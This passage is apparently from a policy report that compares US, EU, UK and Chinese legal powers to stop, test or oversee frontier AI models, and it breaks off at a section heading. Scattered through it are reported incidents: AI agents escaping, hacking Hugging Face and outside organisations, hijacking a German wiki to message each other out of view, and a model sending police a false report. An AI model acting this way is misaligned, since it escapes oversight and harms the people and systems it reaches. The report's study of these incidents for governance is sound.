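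When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February, he wanted wider military use of Claude, without the company's limits. Some experts said using the act this way would be unprecedented, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave Hegseth a fair argument for removing contract terms, since the model would stay the same. The argument for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude would be weaker, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and companies can by default reject orders for items they don't supply. The same objection would apply if a government ordered a developer to train hacking skills out of a model.

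Hegseth used procurement law instead, so the courts never ruled on the threat. If he had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because wilfully disobeying it is a crime, and asked a judge to suspend the order.

The act's information power is better established, because the government already used it on AI developers in a January 2024 survey. A president could revive that survey without new legislation. The Biden administration took about three months to send the first one, but a subpoena to a single company could go out much faster. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to 3D printing, and Newsroom America links that survey to the act. A survey can't stop a model, but officials could learn from it that a training run was coming while they still had time to use another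 power.

Both powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them. A stopgap spending act that became law in early September set that date, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that would continue after a lapse, but neither power is among them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that the Defense Production Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the president can't use the act to seize a model's weights.

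A House bill would renew the act for five years but allow priority and allocation orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also limit control over a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. A president could still declare an emergency over a dangerous model, but would have to do so openly.

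### Emergency powers over foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. He can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Sanctions can take effect the same day, and violators face up to 20 years in prison.

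IEEPA works better against foreign developers than American ones. In December 2021 the Treasury used it to bar Americans from investing in the Chinese facial-recognition company SenseTime. The president could also use it to cut a foreign laboratory off from American cloud computing, which might halt a training run. But when an American company releases a model to American users, there is no obvious foreign transaction to block. The government might point to foreign shareholders, such as Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI. That argument would extend IEEPA to a large part of the American economy, so a judge would probably hesitate to accept it.

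Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok partly for this reason. A chatbot's answers closely resemble informational materials, and published weights might count too. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June export order, has raised this argument in court. The Harvard Law Review essay on that order called IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for it than export law. The essay did cite American sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services, as one helpful precedent for the government.

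Commerce has separate rules for information technology that comes from foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. These rules stem from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which relies on IEEPA. If Commerce finds that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, it can prohibit the transaction or attach conditions. In June 2024 it used the rules to ban the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce normally gives the companies involved a chance to respond, so a case takes months.

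Commerce could try to use these rules to keep American businesses from using a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, though copies would remain on people's computers. It could not easily use them on a model an American company built at home, because the 2019 order was aimed at foreign technology. No such order against an AI developer is publicly known.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a foreign connection, so it is probably the federal agency best placed to act against a release inside the United States. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

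A deception case would be easier for the FTC to prove than an unfairness case, but it would be a poor way to stop a model, because a developer that had exaggerated its safeguards could correct the claim and keep selling. A developer that says openly that some jailbreaks are inevitable, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, has hardly deceived anyone about them. An unfairness case could challenge the release itself, but the FTC would have to show that the likely harm outweighed the benefits of a product that millions of people find useful.

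The FTC can get a temporary court order within days if it has strong evidence, but more often it investigates for months or years and then settles. A settlement can require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. The FTC could seek the same remedy against a frontier developer that had obtained training data by deception, but it would have more trouble stopping training that hadn't yet harmed or misled any consumer.

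The agency has also taken a narrower view of its power. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation.

The FTC's current inquiry into frontier developers became public on September 30, 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations.

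In the latest publicly reported step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. So far the FTC has only compelled information, which gives the government some of what it might otherwise hear in a voluntary briefing, but well after the incidents happened.

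### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally or to damage one. Prosecutors could use it against a person who hacks a hospital with the help of a public model, but they would have a much weaker case against the developer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't aid an attack merely by running a general service that the attackers use.

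When a developer's own agents hack another company, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, there may be nobody else to charge. But the law still requires intent, so prosecutors would need evidence that somebody at the developer meant the agents to break in, or perhaps that managers knew about it and let it continue. A developer can more easily claim to be surprised by one incident than by several.

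A prosecution would take years, though a convicted company can forfeit the equipment used in the crime. A victim might get a faster result by suing, since the act lets people who have suffered certain losses seek damages and an injunction. A developer ordered to keep its agents out of other people's systems might have to suspend the training runs in which the agents reach them. A court would have little reason to ban the model itself if the developer could contain it. No prosecution of a frontier developer under the act is publicly known.

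### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court for a much broader order, which would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the lawsuit in San Francisco.

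The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the development of superintelligence.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents, which the plaintiffs say the company discovered only days later. It then lists other incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Much of the rest of the opening is the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.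 They also cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Those warnings are fair evidence that the companies knew of the danger. But quoting them in court may make companies share less for fear of lawsuits, as the Frontier Model Forum worries.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property. To prove that a practice is unlawful, they must point to another law that it breaks, and no statute makes it illegal to develop superintelligence. California judges can also decline such a case if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on the country's leading AI developers would require that. The plaintiffs have a better argument in the hacking incidents, which may involve breaches of existing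 law, but those incidents would more naturally justify an order to contain the agents than one to stop all new models.

If the plaintiffs won, the judge could stop both training and release, but only by the companies sued. A court can grant a temporary order within days, though it would need strong evidence for one this drastic. California's attorney general could bring a similar case without showing a financial loss. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

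### Is a model protected speech?

A developer could challenge many of these orders under the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) and *Junger v. Daley* (2000), both about export rules for encryption software, federal appeals courts held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The *Bernstein* court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

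Weights look more like the DVD program than like an essay. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read for ideas, and the danger comes from running them. A developer has a better speech claim over how its model answers than over the weights. Rozenshtein notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as expression, although several justices questioned how broadly this applies. How it applies to training a model is unsettled.

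Courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance, but they have occasionally allowed them for national security. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information. An order to recall a model's weights would have the same problem once other people had copies.

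### Hearings, judges and Congress

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that the June export order provided neither. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticised the order for providing even less process than the voluntary framework.

In an emergency, however, officials may act first and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, when it let Chicago destroy food that inspectors thought was rotten. National security officials can make a similar argument about a dangerous model, and explaining the threat publicly may help an adversary.

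Officials have the best reason to skip a hearing just before an open-weight release, because a developer can't take back weights once it has published them. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off later, so giving a few days' notice often does little harm. But the developer's free-speech claim is also strongest before an open-weight release, because it is about to publish something.

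Companies can usually ask a judge to overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency. Congress exempted export controls from most of this review, which makes them attractive to an agency that wants to act quickly. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

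Courts also look for clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic importance. Rozenshtein expects this "major questions" doctrine to count against ambitious uses of the Defense Production Act, and cites the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of IEEPA. Either approach would be a problem for a government that claimed an old emergency statute allowed it to set up a licensing system for AI.

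Government lawyers can reasonably reply that Congress wrote these laws broadly because it could not foresee every threat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy, and judges are reluctant to overrule officials who know more about a threat than they do. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But Congress had named TikTok in that law, so the case is better evidence that Congress could give the government power over dangerous models than that the president already has it.

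### The powers compared

The speeds and answers in the table are estimates where nobody has yet used a power in this way.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Stop training? | Stop a US release? | Recall published weights? | Used on an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priorities and allocation | A national defence need | Days | Perhaps, by diverting computing power | Doubtful | No | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
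| Defense Production Act: surveys and subpoenas | A need for information about industry | Days to months | No | No | No | Yes, in 2024 |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Same day | Perhaps, for foreign developers that use US services | Doubtful for an American developer | No | Yes, on SenseTime; no known order against an American developer |
| Foreign technology rules | A risky transaction in a foreign adversary's technology | Months | No | Foreign models only | No, but might forbid some uses | No known case |
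| FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | Usually months or years | Unlikely | Possibly | No, but might make the developer delete its own copy | Yes; demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional hacking or damage | Years for a prosecution | Only indirectly | Unlikely | No | No known prosecution |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Days for a temporary order; years for a judgment | Possibly | Possibly | No | Suit against five companies filed in November 2026 |
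| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to a foreign person | Hours | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff | Only indirectly, as in June 2026 | No; the rules largely exempt published software | Yes, on Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Procurement exclusion | A supply-chain risk finding | Days | No | No | No | Yes, on Anthropic in March 2026 |

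## What authority do the EU, the UK and China hold?

The European Union can legally demand access to a frontier model, fine its developer and have the model withdrawn from the European market. Britain has no such powers over frontier models, but its AI Security Institute has more money than its American counterpart and received Mythos before the EU did. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment deals mostly with the content of the chatbot's answers.

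### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users.

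A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A company planning a training run that large may know this months before it has a model to test. The notice only has to show that the model meets the criterion, so officials learn from it that a powerful model is coming, but not what the model can do.

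Under *Article 55*, reproduced by RGPD, the developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks from the model's development, sale and use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

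Most large Western developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. Signatories normally send the Commission a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. This report tells officials more than California requires, because they receive more than the public version.

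The EU's definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's. It includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious security breaches such as the theft of a model's weights, which California's definition covers only if someone dies or is hurt.

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the EU that the American state laws probably would not have required. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, and a Commission spokesperson would not say when the Commission received the report. If it came months later, officials will have to decide how much delay the law allows.

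### What the Commission can do since August 2

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. On August 2, 2026 it gained the power to do so through its AI Office:

- **Information:** it can demand documents and answers from a developer.
- **Testing:** it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand the access they need.
- **Corrective measures:** it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
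- **Fines:** it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's powers over general-purpose models stayed on schedule when it amended the AI Act in July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* explains. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and some coverage gives the mistaken impression that it postponed the powers over general-purpose models too. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising products that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

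The European Commission has stronger testing powers than CAISI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access the developer's own staff have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing, so that it can't train its next model on the test questions.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request can be fined.

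The July regulation goes further in urgent cases, letting the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the regulation rests on two clauses of the Act about how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings for fines, and neither mentions an emergency ban. The EU has no general approval regime, so a developer that has met its duties can release a model without waiting for the Commission's agreement.

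### How the Commission has used its powers

On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion fails. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24. The firm had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

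In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that officials had also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

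Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and agents that escape during testing may well be running on such models. The Commission can answer that developers must assess risks arising from a model's development, which would make little sense if the law applied only after release. That seems the better reading for a model that the company later sells in Europe, but it is much less convincing for an experimental model that the company never sells.

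The AI Office also has few staff for its workload. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget, and it can draw on a panel of 60 outside scientists. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups argued that the EU relies too heavily on developers' own statements and needs to verify them. The Commission has the legal power to verify them, but by the end of November it had not publicly reported a compulsory evaluation of any model.

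Any severe measure would also annoy the US government. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may therefore hesitate to recall an American model, even though it has the legal power to do so.

### The EU's attempt to get Mythos

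The EU's new law was of little help in spring 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was not selling in the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that the Commission had spent weeks asking for access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the AI Office its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and security briefings.

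Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier then said the Commission would use its August powers to get access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, and by June 1 Anthropic had offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) quotes an ENISA spokesperson as saying that "the conditions are still being agreed", so ENISA may not have used the model that month. The export order followed eleven days later, and even after Commerce withdrew it, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

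Regnier's threat may have helped, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling its other models in Europe, but the threat's legal basis was doubtful. The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and a free release through an online interface can count. A model that no European customer can get does not clearly meet that test. The Commission's legal position probably became stronger on July 1, when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so full access to Fable 5 might let the Commission examine the capability that Anthropic restricts in Mythos 5.

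That would help officials assess the danger, but it would not give European power companies a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The Commission's testing powers are for investigating a model and its developer, whereas ENISA wanted Mythos for defence.

### Complaints about dependence on Washington

The June 12 export order made this dependence look worse. Four days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had, in effect, used what some Europeans called a "kill switch" for the first time. No European government had a formal say in the decision.

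The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the cutoff a milestone that would be unwise to downplay. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, it argued that governments and companies should prioritize control over their digital dependencies. It thought a large or lasting cutoff of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely, but still a concrete risk.

American users also lost access to the models, but the allies' complaint is well founded because American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A European bank that had built its security work around the model would have had to wait for an American official's decision, with no published standard for how that decision would be made.

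Europe can't easily solve this by regulating American developers more strictly, because the Commission can block a model from the European market but can't force Washington to allow access to one. Governments that want a reliable supply would need their own models or open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off remotely. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, which raises separate security concerns.

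### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain set up its testing body in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, and it can't block a release. According to one published comparison, its budget is about eight times CAISI's.

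The institute has used the money to build technical skill that developers appear to value, judging by its work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It also publishes results on unreleased or restricted American models, which CAISI has mostly stopped doing.

In the institute's April 2026 evaluation, for example, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

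These figures let outsiders check Anthropic's warnings against results from a body that wasn't selling the model. They did not establish how dangerous Mythos Preview would be in practice, because the sample of ten attempts was small, the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025, and the institute still has no statutory power to demand a model.

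Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that run certain online services and ask a court to block those services. But the Act is aimed at illegal content and harm to children, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that is dangerous because it can find software flaws.

### Joint testing

The British institute sometimes works with other countries. It tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before the models' release in late 2024, and the two institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. An international network of such institutes, founded in November 2024 with ten members including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada, has also run joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. A 2025 exercise covered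 AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks.

The network mostly compares testing methods on models that anyone can obtain. These comparisons are useful because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test differently. But the comparisons give smaller members little help with an unreleased American model, which they can test only if the developer, and sometimes the US government, agrees. China does not belong to the network.

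### Filing and assessment in China

China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. The requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the assessments with its provincial offices.

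The company first assesses its service or hires someone to do it. It then files the results with the provincial office, along with details of the model, its training data and its safeguards. Officials can test the service themselves before the national regulator accepts the filing. A company that launches without a filing risks an order to suspend the service, so the filing requirement works much like an approval regime.

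Under a 2024 technical standard, the assessment covers 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. On another set of harmless questions, including some about Chinese politics and history, the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a developer can't pass by making the chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

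Most of this has little to do with what American officials call dangerous capabilities. The tests check what a chatbot will answer, so a model that is excellent at hacking could pass if its filters kept that skill hidden. The 2024 standard urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware or biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. In September 2025 a standards committee under the CAC published a broader, non-binding framework that covers weapons and loss of control.

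The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without an assessment. A content assessment could also easily miss a weakness like the one CAISI found in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with software exploits.

Chinese officials can also influence developers through private requests, which few companies there would defy, so they could probably stop a model they considered dangerous. It is harder to tell whether they would recognise one, because the Chinese government publishes no evaluation comparable to the British test of Mythos Preview.

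### How the three compare

| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report to the government? | Yes: large models, serious incidents and, on request, documents | No general duty for frontier models | Yes, before offering a public service |
| Can officials demand a model for testing? | Yes, for models the Act covers | No | Yes, for services that need an assessment |
| Can officials stop a release? | In an urgent case, or by requiring withdrawal later | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
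| Main subject of testing | Systemic risks, including cyberattack, weapons and loss of control | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Content of answers |
| Technical capacity | 38 staff on AI safety in July 2026, plus outside experts | Large specialist institute with a published record | Little public evidence on dangerous capabilities |
| Access to Mythos models | Offer to ENISA on June 1, 2026; conditions then unsettled | Early access by agreement | No known access |

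Britain's record suggests that a government can get useful access without compulsion if its testers offer developers something they want. This approach has worked so far partly because a few companies chose to cooperate. A developer with a worrying model and a tight release schedule could still refuse access, and Britain could only object.

The EU is better placed to deal with that refusal, at least on paper, because the Commission has a legal right to the model. If it hired enough good testers, it could also match Britain's skill. For now, it would have trouble running several demanding evaluations at once. China shows that a government can require checks before release on a large scale, but its checks would need very different tests to detect dangerous capabilities in a model like Mythos Preview.

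## Do voluntary commitments bind developers in practice?

Like Britain, the United States relies mostly on what developers agree to do. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually risks little more than embarrassment. But a commitment can have more force if the government can punish the company in some other way.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Stan reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

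The accord has four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
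2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The fourth step, a board committee, addresses a weakness reported the same day. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. If the report is right, staff saw the danger but could not get managers to act. A board committee gives staff somewhere else to take such warnings, but it helps only if directors are willing to overrule executives.

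The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

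Trump called the accord "morally binding". In legal terms, that means it isn't binding.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord had no deadlines or penalties when the companies signed it, and it doesn't require them to tell the government anything. An auditor who found that a new model could hack into power stations would report to the company's own directors. The companies promised less on this than in 2023, when they agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments.

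AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an article on a news-summary site, claims that the administration made incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies on October 9. That would fill much of the gap, but the claim is doubtful because the article itself describes the penalties as unclear, and accounts from December still describe the accord as voluntary.

Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety. A few days later he announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The announcement, as the Associated Press reported it, did not mention the accord. The force formally adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By December it was agreeing on deadlines with the six companies, which makes Clayton the overseer in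 practice. Trump does not seem to have created the board, unless the task force is what he had in mind.

The deadlines date from a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene the board committee.

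These dates make the accord easier to check, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm that has not yet examined any models.

It may also have trouble finding a good evaluator in four weeks. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also covers one of the best known, the research nonprofit METR. Other evaluators may want legal protection before they take on the work.

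### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies have had longer to act on the White House commitments of 2023. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric. They applied it to the 16 companies that had signed by then, using only what each company had made public.

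OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the 16 companies averaged a little over half. They scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

The scores are mainly evidence that outsiders had no way to tell whether a company had kept its promise. They do not prove that the 11 companies with zeros left their weights unprotected, because a company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons for keeping quiet. Some of the 16 companies also don't build frontier models. Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

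A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can contest whether it has broken a promise. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Google made similar promises about transparency at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word, TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and it had earlier described the March version as experimental. It also told TIME that it gave the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

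Millions of people could use the "experimental" version, so the parliamentarians had the better argument. But no regulator or court could decide what counted as a release, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

Government testing has a somewhat better record, though it was slow to arrive. Google and Microsoft promised outside testing in July 2023 but didn't agree to share early models with CAISI until almost three years later, in the deal described in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The delay didn't break that promise, because it let the companies choose the outside experts.

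### When a promise gains legal force

A voluntary promise can become enforceable indirectly. If a company falsely advertises that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, investors could sue over misleading statements in its prospectus. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that writes a promise into its published safety framework can be fined for breaking it.

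These routes give firms an incentive to word their commitments vaguely. Critics can check whether a firm kept a promise to test every model for 30 days, but a court would have very little basis for finding a promise of "robust" controls false.

The promises Anthropic made in June 2026 to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back online are the clearest case of voluntary commitments backed by a possible penalty. Commerce can restore its export controls, so Anthropic has a much stronger reason to keep those promises than the ones it signed in September.

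### Why developers cooperate

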